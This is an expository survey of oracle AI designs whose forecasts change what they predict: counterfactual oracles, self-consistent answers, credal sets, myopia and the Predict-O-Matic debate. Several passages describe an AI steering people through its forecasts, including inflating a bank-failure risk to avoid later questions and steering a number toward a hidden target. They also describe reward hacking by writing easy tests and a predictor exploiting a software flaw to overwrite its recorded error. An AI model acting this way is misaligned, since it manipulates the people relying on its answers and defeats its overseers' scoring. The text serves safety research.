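Warnings are perhaps the best use for such a system. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to prove false, because they mean to prevent what it predicts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) Suppose the unread baseline for another bank is 60%. The oracle reports this figure, the regulator steps in, and the risk falls to 5%. If the forecast is scored on what happened, its expected penalty is 0.35, and an oracle trained on such scores would learn to stop giving warnings that work. A counterfactual oracle isn't penalized when people act on its warning, because it is scored only when nobody receives the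 warning.

The drawback is that its answer is generally wrong about the world in which people read it, which Heitzig considers the only world that matters to those readers. When a forecast of 21% is published, the risk becomes 27.3%, an error of 6.3 points. The forecast of 15% that scored best under squared error was off by 10.5 points, so in this example the oracle that ignores readers' reactions has a smaller error than the one that accounts for them.

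### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the answer was erased, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people read the answer, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been if the answer had been erased, plus 60% of the predicted profit, as in the reaction given earlier. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was a list of 26 digits, with a 1 marking the company and zeros elsewhere. It learned only from episodes in which the answer was erased.

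The network's mean squared error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on episodes in which people read the answer, because it had learned to predict what a company would earn if nobody read the prediction. Once the network predicts this profit x exactly, the company earns 0.7x + 0.6x = 1.3x after the prediction is published, so the prediction is too low by 0.3x. The squared error is 0.09x², and the average of x² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5. If the operators ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error should therefore settle near 19.1, a typical miss of 4.4.

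The size of the error varies widely between companies. For the company with an unread profit of 0, the prediction is exactly right even when published. For the company with an unread profit of 25, the network predicts 25, but the company earns 32.5 once the prediction is published. A self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 43.75.

The experiment confirms that a learner trained only on episodes in which its answer was erased converges on the values that occur when nobody reads the answer, and it shows how far these can differ from the values that follow publication. It does not test the safety claim. The network's only input is which of 26 companies it has been asked about, so it cannot represent its readers, let alone manipulate them. Ordinary training would have changed its predictions, but it would still have been harmless.

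### What the operators have to do

The scorer has to be able to settle the question by itself. "Will the bank fail within the year?" qualifies if a public register records failures. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the harder example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. The operators would have to run a trial without ever seeing the oracle's prediction. If they skip the trial, the published answers lose their value too, because the oracle was never rewarded for getting such answers right.

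A counterfactual oracle can write answers as long as its operators like, because it cannot gain reward by influencing a reader. The same paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a short list of allowed answers. Operators can also ask a counterfactual oracle many questions in one episode and, if the answers are erased, reward it with the sum of the scores.

They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome and a probability o, and the scorer treats the named outcome as the event. If h increases with o, as o² does between 0 and 1, the oracle gets its highest expected score by naming the most probable outcome. Suppose the bank has a 70% chance of surviving, a 20% chance of merging and a 10% chance of failing. An honest probability for "survive" has an expected score of 0.7² = 0.49, compared with 0.04 for "merge" and 0.01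 for "fail".

A stricter rule is that the operators must never ask again after an erasure. They will be tempted to, because they still want a forecast and a second oracle is available. But if the first oracle expects them to consult the second, its prediction for the case of erasure has to include the effects of the second oracle's answer. In the bank example, the second oracle forecasts 21%, depositors read it, and the risk rises to 27.3%. The first oracle therefore forecasts 27.3% in every episode, including those in which people read its answer and nobody consults the second oracle. If the operators would turn to a third oracle after an erasure of the second's answer, the first one's forecast is 29.2%, and with more oracles it approaches 30%, the self-consistent answer that the design was meant to avoid.

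An early reply to Armstrong's scrubber proposed building such a chain deliberately, in case people don't behave sensibly when they receive a blank. Oracle 0 says nothing, and each later oracle predicts what would happen if the previous one were used instead. For the bank, oracles 1 to 3 would say 21%, 27.3% and 29.2%. The operators would pick an oracle at random from 0 to 3, most often oracle 3, so that each one is sometimes actually used. The proposed chain stops at 3 because an endless chain would converge on a self-consistent answer, and where there are several, subtle feedback would determine which one.

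How people respond to a blank matters even if they never ask again. Depositors who are used to a yearly forecast may take a missing one as a bad sign. If a blank screen alone raised the risk to 26%, the oracle would predict 26%. It predicts a world in which people expected an answer and did not get one, which can differ from a world that never had an oracle. Operators could reduce the difference by making erasures routine, so that people don't treat them as a warning.

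An oracle that has to learn from experience learns more slowly when erasures are rare, because it gets feedback only from erased episodes. The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the oracle already knows how to maximise its reward, in which case the erasure probability ε does not matter. With one question per episode, collecting a thousand training cases takes about a million questions if one episode in a thousand is erased, and about ten thousand if one in ten is. The users lose about a thousand answers either way, but that is a thousandth of the total in the first case and a tenth in the second. Putting a hundred questions in each episode cuts the million episodes to ten thousand, but the total number of questions stays the same, and the cases provide less information than independent ones would, because banks tend to fail together. If each outcome takes a year to arrive, learning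 is slow at any erasure rate.

### Random training cases and a second copy of the world

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, interprets the counterfactual oracle as supervised learning, a standard machine learning method, on randomly chosen episodes. In supervised learning, developers give a system questions with the correct answers and adjust it until its own answers match. On this interpretation, the erased episodes are the training set, and people use the trained system in the remaining episodes.

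Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* why ordinary supervised learning often has no problem with self-fulfilling answers. The correct answers in the training data don't depend on what the system says, so it can't improve its training score by influencing them. After deployment it keeps answering as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. The problem arises when the correct answers come from a world that has already seen the system's predictions, as when developers keep training a stock predictor on prices that traders set after reading its forecasts. Erasing a prediction before anyone reads it makes the correct answer independent of it again.

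Because the erased episodes are chosen at random from the questions people are asking now, what the system learns from them should hold for the other questions too. Developers could also train on records from before the oracle existed, without erasing any answers, but those records may be out of date. Ten years ago the bank had different depositors and competitors, and perhaps no customers who consulted an AI. A sensible developer would probably use both, with old records for most of the training and erased episodes to keep the system up to date.

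Everitt and colleagues also describe the oracle's objective without random draws, using a twin network, a diagram that contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual copy. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. No arrow leads from the actual copy to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. On this view, erasure is one way of training a system towards the objective, and another procedure that did the same would create the same incentives. Everitt and colleagues expect solutions of this type to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

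### Erasure as a symbol

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong answered in 2019 that a sequence predictor is enough. Such a system predicts the next observation from a record of past predictions and observations. Whenever an erasure occurs, the designers add a special symbol to the record. To get a counterfactual prediction, they add the symbol before asking, whether or not people will read the answer. The system then predicts what usually follows a record that ends in an erasure.

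Armstrong argued that this makes the output easier to interpret. With the symbol, the prediction means "what would have been observed if nobody had seen this", which doesn't depend on how people react to it. Without the symbol, the only correct predictions are self-confirming ones, and people have no idea what those would be unless they understand the world very well.

Designers can also ask for the prediction both with and without the symbol and compare the two. For the bank, a sequence predictor that had found the self-consistent answer would give 30% without the symbol and 21% with it. The nine-point difference measures how much of the 30% comes from people reacting to the forecast, and a large difference would be a reason to handle the question with care. This check requires some trust in the unerased prediction, which has all the problems that erasure was meant to remove.

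Armstrong extended the construction to systems that do more than answer, by blocking some of the routes through which an action can affect the outcome and leaving others open. Let b be the variable on a blocked route, such as how many depositors hear the news, and let â be a default action, such as staying silent. The system rates each action a by

Σ P(b = β | â) · 𝔼(S | b = β, a),

where the sum runs over the possible values β of b. It evaluates the action's other effects normally, but treats b as though it had taken the default action. A system could in this way take account of how a regulator will respond while gaining nothing from frightening depositors. An oracle whose only influence is through its readers is the special case in which the blocked route is the only one.

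### Erasure only in a model

Holtman's design uses no real erasures. His oracle is an agent whose only possible action is to display a text on a screen. Its machine learning system builds a model of the real world from past observations. The designers use this model to construct a second, imaginary world, identical except that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which text would best predict events in the imaginary world, then displays that text in the real one.

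The users of this oracle always receive its answer, but this makes learning harder, because the system has to predict what people do when the screen is blank and has no observations of that situation. Holtman calls Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures a kind of exploration, meaning an action that a system takes to learn from the result. To avoid erasures, he suggests using data from times when people asked about something else. If depositors read a forecast of next month's rainfall, they learned nothing about the bank, so their behaviour that month shows what they do without a bank forecast.

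This works only as well as the learning system's judgement of which answers are uninformative. For example, a rainfall forecast that predicts a drought also gives readers information about a bank that lends to farmers. When the learned model gets such a case wrong, the oracle will give a confident forecast for a world that does not behave as the model assumes, and no erased episode will expose the mistake. A modest number of real erasures would test for such mistakes, and Holtman's design does not rule them out.

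### Putting the assumption into the question

An even simpler approach is to state the assumption in the question, by asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody learns the answer. Heitzig credits proposals of this kind to two publications by Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, who are working on a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals in it. This attribution needs some correction, because *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is about uncertainty over which theory of the world is true, not forecasts that change what they predict. It derives upper bounds on the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm, so that a guardrail can reject the action if the bound is too high.

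The assumption that nobody learns the answer can be ambiguous. Suppose a system knows that its operators publish every forecast, and they ask it to assume that this one goes unpublished. To accept this, it has to give up some other belief. Perhaps the computers broke down, or perhaps the operators saw the forecast and thought it too alarming to release. The second explanation suggests that the bank is in trouble, so it would push the forecast up. Using a random draw to decide whether the answer is read removes the ambiguity, because the draw doesn't depend on the bank's condition. A real erasure procedure therefore helps even a system that could understand the question in words.

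*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the other work that Heitzig cites, also refers to Armstrong and O'Rourke. In its version, the trainers ask how probable the event would be if the system were to output a particular number q, while granting that it might prefer another answer. They repeat the question for other values of q, but never ask what would happen if the answer went unread. The correct replies are the values of the reaction function, which for the bank are 21% when q is 0%, 27.3% when q is 21%, and 30% when q is 30%.

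This gives up one of the main attractions of the counterfactual oracle, because the system now has to predict how readers react to its answers. In exchange, its predictions describe worlds in which somebody reads those answers. Fornasiere and colleagues think that training on such questions can still keep the system from learning to prefer one outcome over another, since the trainers supply q and the system only reports what would follow from it. They call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. Part of the difficulty, as Heitzig observes, is that we can only see what follows the answer people actually received. If the operators publish 21%, what happens to the bank is evidence about g(21%), but what would have happened after a forecast of 30% remains a guess.

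## Giving an answer that stays true once it is read

The counterfactual oracle's forecast leaves out the effect of its own answer. Heitzig argues that the forecast should include this effect, because people consult an oracle to act on its answers, so an answer should be correct about the world in which they have read it. In the bank example, that answer is 30%. A depositor who believes it and withdraws her money is acting on a figure that already accounts for her reaction and everyone else's.

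He worries about the oracle choosing among several answers that would all come true. The original bank leaves it no such choice, but other questions do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by one unit at each step. The chance of a move up equals the forecast the system has just published, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range comes true. A system could announce 75% whenever the number is below some target and 25% whenever it is above. The number would then drift towards the target by an average of half a unit per step and stay near it. Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would still show them to be accurate.

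Accuracy does not limit this kind of steering. One hidden goal Heitzig fears is a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. Squared error would even encourage that preference here, because a true forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, while a true forecast of 25% or 75% has one of about 0.19. A designer who accepts the oracle's influence therefore has to both find answers that stay true and keep the system from choosing among them.

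### How training can settle on a self-consistent answer

Developers can reach such an answer by retraining repeatedly. They publish a forecast, see how often banks of this kind fail, and publish that frequency as the next forecast. For the bank, this gives the same sequence as the chain of oracles: 21%, 27.3%, 29.2%, approaching 30%. Because the risk changes by 0.3 points for each one-point change in the forecast, each round removes 70% of the remaining error.

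Another method changes the training calculation itself. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts a system in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its penalty. Under squared error, the expected penalty changes with the forecast p at the rate

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term comes from the gap between the forecast and the resulting risk, and the second from the forecast's effect on that risk. Stop-gradient training drops the second term because it treats g(p) as a fixed number at each step. At 30% the first term is zero, so the forecast stays there. The two terms sum to 0.12 at that point, so gradient descent on both would lower the forecast until they cancel at 15%, which gets the best expected score under direct scoring.

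Both methods evaluate a forecast against an outcome they treat as fixed. For any fixed outcome probability, the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, so training can converge only to a forecast that matches the risk it produces. Direct scoring also compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause, so the oracle scores better by keeping depositors calm.

Stop-gradient training is fairly ordinary, because training on recorded outcomes already works this way. A register of bank failures, for example, contains only a 1 or a 0 for each bank, so the program cannot calculate how the entry would have changed under another forecast. The forecast's effect on the outcome does influence training when developers use a simulated reader whose reactions the program can calculate, or when the system tries many forecasts and keeps whichever scored best.

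Neither retraining nor stop-gradient training always works. For the version of Holmes whose response changes steadily between 49% and 51%, a forecast of 100% makes him get off early, so retraining gives 0% next. That makes him ride on, and the forecasts alternate forever. Stop-gradient training settles at 50% if its steps are small enough. With the regulator who steps in above 25%, retraining settles into a cycle of 5%, 22.5% and 27.75%, with a rescue every third year. If the outcome rises by more than one point for each one-point rise in the forecast, both methods move away from the self-consistent answer, as Armstrong's averaging oracle did near −2.

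When several self-consistent answers exist, the starting forecast can decide which one training reaches. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. In his model, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true. Retraining climbs to 90% if it starts at 81% but falls to 10% if it starts at 79%, and the developers may have chosen the starting forecast without considering the founder.

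The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an oracle giving a self-consistent answer can predict the probabilities perfectly and still have an arbitrarily bad expected score by its own measure.

How strange an oracle's answers could get depends partly on how it searches for them. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, a purely predictive AI would lead people into bizarre outcomes only if bizarre forecasts confirmed themselves well compared with ordinary ones and the AI could explore widely enough to find them. Retraining and stop-gradient training usually make modest changes to the current forecast, so they are less likely to reach a forecast like SUPERINT than a program that tests every possible answer. The search method hardly matters for a single probability, because even an exhaustive search covers only the numbers from 0 to 1, but it matters much more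 if the oracle can answer in free text.

### Separate code that chooses what to release

Bengio and colleagues divide the work between two parts. A predictor estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and a separate program, the scaffold, decides which answer to release. Suppose the question is whether y will happen, given x. An answer q qualifies if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability. They call this the performative prediction consistency constraint. The notation do(answer = q) comes from the study of causation and means that somebody sets the answer to q from outside. The predictor has to work out what the announcement would cause, without treating it as a clue. If it merely learned that a well-informed oracle had announced 50%, it might conclude that the bank's accounts were in a bad way. When the scaffold sets the answer to 50%, the predictor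 may revise only its view of what happens afterwards. As with the training questions of Fornasiere and colleagues, its replies for different values of q trace out the reaction function, and for the bank only 30% satisfies the constraint.

Training is meant to keep the predictor from favoring answers for their effects, so the scaffold chooses among them, using rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues require these rules to be explicit and audited. Acceptable criteria include calibration on a fixed dataset (whether events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time), results on a fixed set of tests, how nearly an answer satisfies the constraint, and how much harm the predictor forecasts from it.

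A written rule can settle cases that scoring leaves open. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both true and scored equally well on squared error. If the rule is to choose the answer with less expected harm, the system releases 10%. The system still steers events, but an auditor can examine the rule it follows. The result is only as good as the rule and the predictor's estimates of harm. The acceptable criteria are also not ranked, so whoever writes the scaffold has to decide what happens when two of them conflict.

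If no answer satisfies the constraint, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the regulator example, that is 25%, the highest forecast that does not trigger a rescue. The bank then has a 28.5% chance of failing, 3.5 points above the forecast. A forecast of 26% would trigger a rescue and cut the risk to 5%, so a rule based on harm would release 26%, even though it overstates the resulting risk by 21 points. Written criteria make this conflict between accuracy and safety visible, but whoever writes them still has to resolve it.

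The scaffold can also withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. If the harm is bank failure, releasing a forecast of 30% raises the risk from 21% to 30%, and the odds from about 0.27 to 0.43, a factor of 1.6. Under a limit of 1.5, depositors would see a blank instead, and the risk would stay at 21% as long as the blank itself did not alarm them. A warning that prompted a rescue would pass this check because it would lower the odds of failure.

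### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes a rule that would remove the need for judgment in the scaffold. His oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a theorem determines which set it reports. The proposal comes from a single-author preprint. Heitzig states that he produced the text with an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, and takes full responsibility for it. The preprint contains proofs and numerical examples, but no experiment with a trained system.

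Requiring only that the set contain the event's probability after people read the set is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies. There is also no smallest qualifying set for the oracle to use. For the founder, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both qualify. These sets have no member in common, so the oracle would again have to choose.

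The stronger requirement takes account of readers who believe only part of the answer. Somebody who reads "10% or 90%" may decide to believe 90%, and nothing in the answer rules this out. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the reader has adopted the set C. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader adopts some subset C′ of it, so whichever part the reader believes, the resulting probability is still in C. One of these subsets is the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. The resulting probability, f(∅), is the baseline, so every strongly self-consistent set contains it.

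To construct such a set, the oracle starts with the empty set and repeatedly collects the reactions to all subsets of what it has so far. The first round gives the baseline, the next adds the reaction to the baseline, and so on. Adding members to the input set never removes reactions from the output, because every subset of the original set is still a subset of the enlarged one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any rule from sets to sets with this property leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of these unchanged sets, the least fixed point, lies inside all the others.

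The oracle reports the least fixed point. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the Knaster–Tarski theorem does not require continuity, so an answer exists even when a regulator acts at a sharp threshold. If readers do not react, the reported set shrinks to the ordinary forecast. The rule treats failure and survival alike, so it favours neither high nor low probabilities.

The rounds may approach a number without ever reaching it. If depositors react to the highest figure in the set, the bank's set grows to include every forecast in the retraining sequence, but never 30%, the limit they approach. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which contain the limits of their members.

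The construction also works for questions with three or more outcomes, for which no scoring rule could keep the error small. Suppose a bank may survive, merge or fail, and depositors respond linearly to the average of the forecasts in the set. If the set must be convex (without dents or holes), the oracle reports the smallest convex set containing every forecast that retraining from the baseline would produce. These forecasts may spiral or zigzag around the self-consistent one. A computer can finish in a finite number of steps if it rounds the set outwards to a grid, which makes the set slightly wider than necessary but never too narrow.

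### The founder's two answers

For the founder, Heitzig assumes that people respond to the midpoint m and width w of the range they read. A wide range unsettles them and pulls her chance of success back towards the 40% she would have had without an answer:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Here g is the reaction to a single number, and it rises with the forecast. The least set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, but neither 80% nor 90%. The procedure starts from the baseline of 40%. This is below 80%, the point that separates the pessimistic outcomes from the optimistic ones, so the reactions lead down to 10% and never reach the optimistic answers.

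An even-handed variant starts from the baseline and all the self-consistent single answers together. It gives every probability from 10% to 90%. Putting each possible answer into the formula shows how much the choice matters to the founder:

| What she and her investors read | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| The least set (between 10% and 40%) | 22% |
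| The even-handed set (10% to 90%) | 41% |

Neither rule leaves the oracle anything to choose, but whoever picks the rule changes the founder's chance of success by 19 points. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better. Neutrality can also lower the founder's chance of success. If the scaffold's criteria counted the start-up's failure as a harm, the scaffold would announce 90%, which would be true once announced and would more than double her chances compared with either set. In his terms, that would bring back the discretion he wants to remove. Whether neutrality is worth the lower chance of success depends on how much one trusts the people who write the criteria, and on whether a harmless preference for successful start-ups could lead to worse preferences.

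### The bank's interval

A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so for simple probabilities Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves that the smallest such interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated retraining from the baseline would reach. The proof assumes that the reaction function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. It also assumes "no overshoot", meaning that reporting a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it.

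The bank's reaction function is continuous and rising. If depositors' reactions to ranges also satisfy the no-overshoot condition, the oracle reports 21% to 30%, which includes both of the forecasts that seemed defensible at the outset. An interval can also help with decisions that depend on a threshold. If an operator wants to release an action only when the risk of harm is below 25%, an estimate of 21% would permit it, but an interval of 21% to 30% would be a reason to abstain or refer the case to someone else.

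Most of the interval is irrelevant to the depositors. Under the no-overshoot condition, the risk after they have read "21% to 30%" lies between g(21%), which is 27.3%, and g(30%), which is 30%. The part of the interval below 27.3% applies only if they behave as though there had been no answer. The interval has to include the baseline because the construction starts from it. But Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes a world its readers are not in, and the same objection applies to more than two-thirds of his own interval.

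Intervals also widen quickly as reactions get stronger. If the bank's depositors react twice as strongly, the answer becomes 21% to 52.5%. For Holmes, who always does the opposite, it is 0% to 100%, which is true but useless to Moriarty. The theorem does not apply to the regulator example because the reaction function drops at 25%. The underlying construction still works, and under the no-overshoot condition it gives 5% to 28.5%. This interval covers the outcomes with and without a rescue, while no single number would be true.

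Small errors in the baseline can matter more than width. The baseline is what happens when people ask and get no answer. If a blank screen raised the bank's risk to 26%, the interval would change only mildly, to 26% to 30%. For the founder, assume for simplicity that her reaction to ranges satisfies the no-overshoot condition. With a baseline of 79%, the oracle would report 10% to 79%, but with a baseline of 81%, it would report 81% to 90%. A two-point error could therefore turn an encouraging answer into a nearly useless one. Designers could measure the baseline by occasionally erasing answers, as in the counterfactual design, but they would need very many cases to tell 79% from 81%.

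The hardest requirement is that the oracle must know how readers would react to answers it never gives. If forecasts come in whole percentages, there are 101 single numbers, 5,151 intervals (counting single numbers) and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Under the no-overshoot condition, the oracle only needs to know the reactions to single numbers, but this condition is an assumption about people and may be wrong. Depositors might find "21% to 30%" more alarming than "30%" because the range suggests that even the oracle is unsure.

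Heitzig suggests that a neural network estimate the probability of the event after each hypothetical answer, while separate code searches for the least set. Because the network predicts a single probability for each set, an ordinary proper scoring rule can grade it. As in stop-gradient training, the search must not send any learning signal back to the network, or the network could learn to influence which set the search finds. Outcomes are still available only for published answers, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unpublished ones as an open question. If the estimates are wrong, the rule of reporting the least set still leaves the oracle no choice, but the set it reports may stop being true once people read it.

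## Training a predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers

Heitzig's rule makes an oracle safer by leaving it nothing to choose. Another approach lets the oracle choose but relies on training to give it no preference about how things turn out. Such an oracle might know that a forecast of 15% would calm the bank's depositors and that one of 50% would frighten them. This knowledge would be harmless because its training never rewarded it for calming or frightening anyone.

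### The case for changing the training

Training strengthens whatever behavior led to good scores. When an oracle's scores depend on how people respond to its answers, training can strengthen a habit of steering people, even if nobody intended it. An oracle trained only on a fixed set of old records, as in ordinary supervised learning, can't improve its scores by steering people.

The oracle could still steer people by accident, but Bengio and colleagues compare reaching a difficult outcome this way to finding a needle in a haystack. To ruin a sound bank through its answers to thousands of customers, an oracle would have to make many mutually consistent errors that all pushed in the same direction. Optimization can find such a pattern if a signal shows that it is getting closer. Without that signal, training is no more likely to produce this pattern than any of the countless other patterns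 of error.

If this is right, operators can use every answer without erasing any, and the argument holds however strongly readers react. The oracle can also model those reactions in detail, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to publish a forecast. But all this depends on a claim about what training will produce, which is much harder to check than a calculation about a scoring rule.

### What myopia rules out

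The best-known property of this kind is myopia. Suppose an oracle answers one question after another, and let ℓₜ be its penalty for answer t. A myopic oracle chooses answer t to minimize the expected value of ℓₜ alone. A far-sighted one minimizes the expected value of ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + ℓₜ₊₂ + …, so it accepts a larger penalty now if this reduces later penalties enough.

Suppose operators ask about the bank every year, and the bank starts each year in the same condition unless it has already failed. After a failure the answer is obvious, so later forecasts carry no penalty. With squared error and one more forecast to come, a far-sighted oracle minimizes

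0.4p² − 0.12p + 0.21 + 0.201(0.79 − 0.3p).

The last term is next year's lowest expected penalty, 0.201, times the chance that the bank survives this year. The sum is lowest when the forecast is about 22.5%. Compared with a forecast of 15%, this raises the oracle's expected penalty by 0.0023 this year but lowers it by 0.0045 next year, because the higher forecast frightens depositors and makes the bank more likely to fail, which would make next year's question trivial. With ten yearly forecasts to make, the oracle's first forecast is about 40%, which raises the first year's risk of failure to 33%.

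A myopic oracle has no such reason, but it still says 15%, because that forecast gets the best expected score this year. To remove this incentive as well, training has to treat this year's outcome as fixed when it adjusts the forecast, as stop-gradient training does. Myopia over time and blindness to the effect of the present answer are therefore two properties, and an oracle can have either without the other. With two yearly forecasts to make, the first one is:

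| | Effect on this year's outcome counts | Effect on this year's outcome ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Only this year's score counts | 15% | 30% |
| Next year's score counts too | 22.5% | 34.5% |

The oracle in the bottom right corner ignores how its forecast affects this year's outcome, but it still gains from a failure that means it won't be asked next year's question, so it overstates the risk. Only the oracle with both properties gives a forecast that is still true after depositors have read it.

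### Why ordinary training is usually short-sighted

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, argued in *Partial Agency* (2019) that supervised learning tends to produce myopia even when no one designs for it. Suppose a neural network could give a slightly worse answer to one question that would make the next question much easier. The first update penalizes the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The second rewards the parts that answered the easy question well, which need not be the parts that made it easy. In the bank example, training that scores each year separately penalizes the higher forecast by 0.0023 but does not credit it with the gain of 0.0045.

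The same parts of the network might happen to do both jobs, in which case their later reward could outweigh what they lost by manipulating. Demski thought this would be fragile, because other parts could answer the easy question equally well and share the reward without having lost anything. Reinforcement learning differs because it deliberately credits earlier actions with later rewards. He called this rough intuition and left open whether anyone could make it formal.

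An outer layer of selection can undo the effect of myopic training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner in effect plays against its own past. Defecting raises its score in the present round and lowers it in the next, so a myopic learner should always defect. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some of these learners came to cooperate, giving up present reward for later reward. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also led to cooperation in some cases.

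Both methods passed when the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner faced the results of its own earlier choices. In a simulated recommendation service, strong population-based learners improved their scores by changing which users they had and what those users liked.

These were toy environments, but the same thing could happen to an oracle. Suppose developers run a hundred oracles for ten years, each on its own group of banks, and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. Even if every update was myopic, the final choice favours an oracle that starts at 40%.

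In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one-step training on tasks that included language models. In one task, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes this reward back to the first step, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass. When the researchers instead based the first step's reward only on an overseer's opinion of the tests, the model did not learn the trick. One-step training also prevented multi-step tricks in two other settings, one of them a grid world where the agent could gain by blocking a camera. These results support the claim that one-step training produces one-step behaviour. One-step training does not help with tricks that fit into a single step, such as the 15% forecast.

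Wei Dai raised a more alarming single-step case in a comment on *Partial Agency*. A very capable predictor might come to value a low recorded error for its own sake. It would answer well while that was the easiest way to keep the number low, then output a string that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers and overwrites the number. Another commenter thought training would settle on simpler goals, but Dai replied that these would score worse on varied data. Demski agreed with Dai that the notions in his post were not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition. Whether training would produce a predictor that values low recorded error is a separate question, which arises even if training does not reward steering.

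### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski turned these problems into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which a company's staff argue about a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it to. An intern worries that several predictions may each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician answers that, unlike a reinforcement learner, the machine only moves its outputs towards what it has observed. It might never reach a self-consistent answer, and its outputs could cycle or wander forever.

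An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if the bank fails costs 21 cents. A trader who can decide whether the bank fails makes 79 cents per contract by betting on failure and causing it, but only 21 cents by betting on survival and ensuring it. The market rewards traders for knowing what others do not, and an easy way to know that something surprising will happen is to cause it. If the parts of a neural network compete for influence as traders compete for money, a part that could affect the world might gain influence by causing the surprising outcomes it predicts, even though the network as a whole is trained only to reduce its error.

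Nobody has shown that the parts of real networks compete like this, and Demski did not claim that they do. He wrote afterwards that he did not confidently stand behind any character's view, and that he meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right. The story is still a useful warning that a system's behaviour depends on how training assigns credit as well as on the objective of minimizing prediction error.

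### Oracles that do not know about themselves

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, hoped to avoid the problem by building a "self-unaware" oracle, which never reasons about the effects of its own output. In his view, a system that chooses its output partly for its effects is already pursuing a goal, and its designers then have to get that goal right, even if it is only "answer my question". People would ask a self-unaware oracle, for example, how somebody would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI, and it could answer without considering what its answer would do.

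He also saw that an oracle might give manipulative answers because of how it searches for them. Suppose a program looks for the single most likely continuation of events, including its own answer. Answer A has a probability of 90% and could lead to any of 500 slightly different outcomes, all equally likely. Answer B has a probability of 10% and leads to only one outcome. Each continuation that starts with A then has a probability of 0.18%, while the one that starts with B has a probability of 10%, so the program picks B. It chooses the answer that makes the future most predictable, although no reward encouraged this. A program that picked a continuation at random, in proportion to its probability, would give answer A nine times out of ten.

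John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that a predictor might stay unaware of itself, and offered a prize for a good counterargument. He thought a predictor would learn about itself only as it learns about anything else, much as an aspiring neuroscientist has to study brains despite having one. It may know of a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts tend to be right, without treating this machine as special. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. A predictor that has to model itself holds its method of prediction twice, as the machinery it uses and as a fact about the world. Using the same machinery for both is simpler, so he expected the two to merge.

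In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought the training data mattered more. If a system's predictions affect the data developers test it against, he expected training to select models that find self-consistent answers, because their predictions come true. If developers train it on data it cannot affect and then freeze it, he thought this probably would not happen. His second claim seems right, but the first needs a qualification. Training selects the bank's self-consistent forecast of 30% only if it treats each outcome as fixed. If developers instead try various forecasts and keep the one with the lowest error, they end up with 15%.

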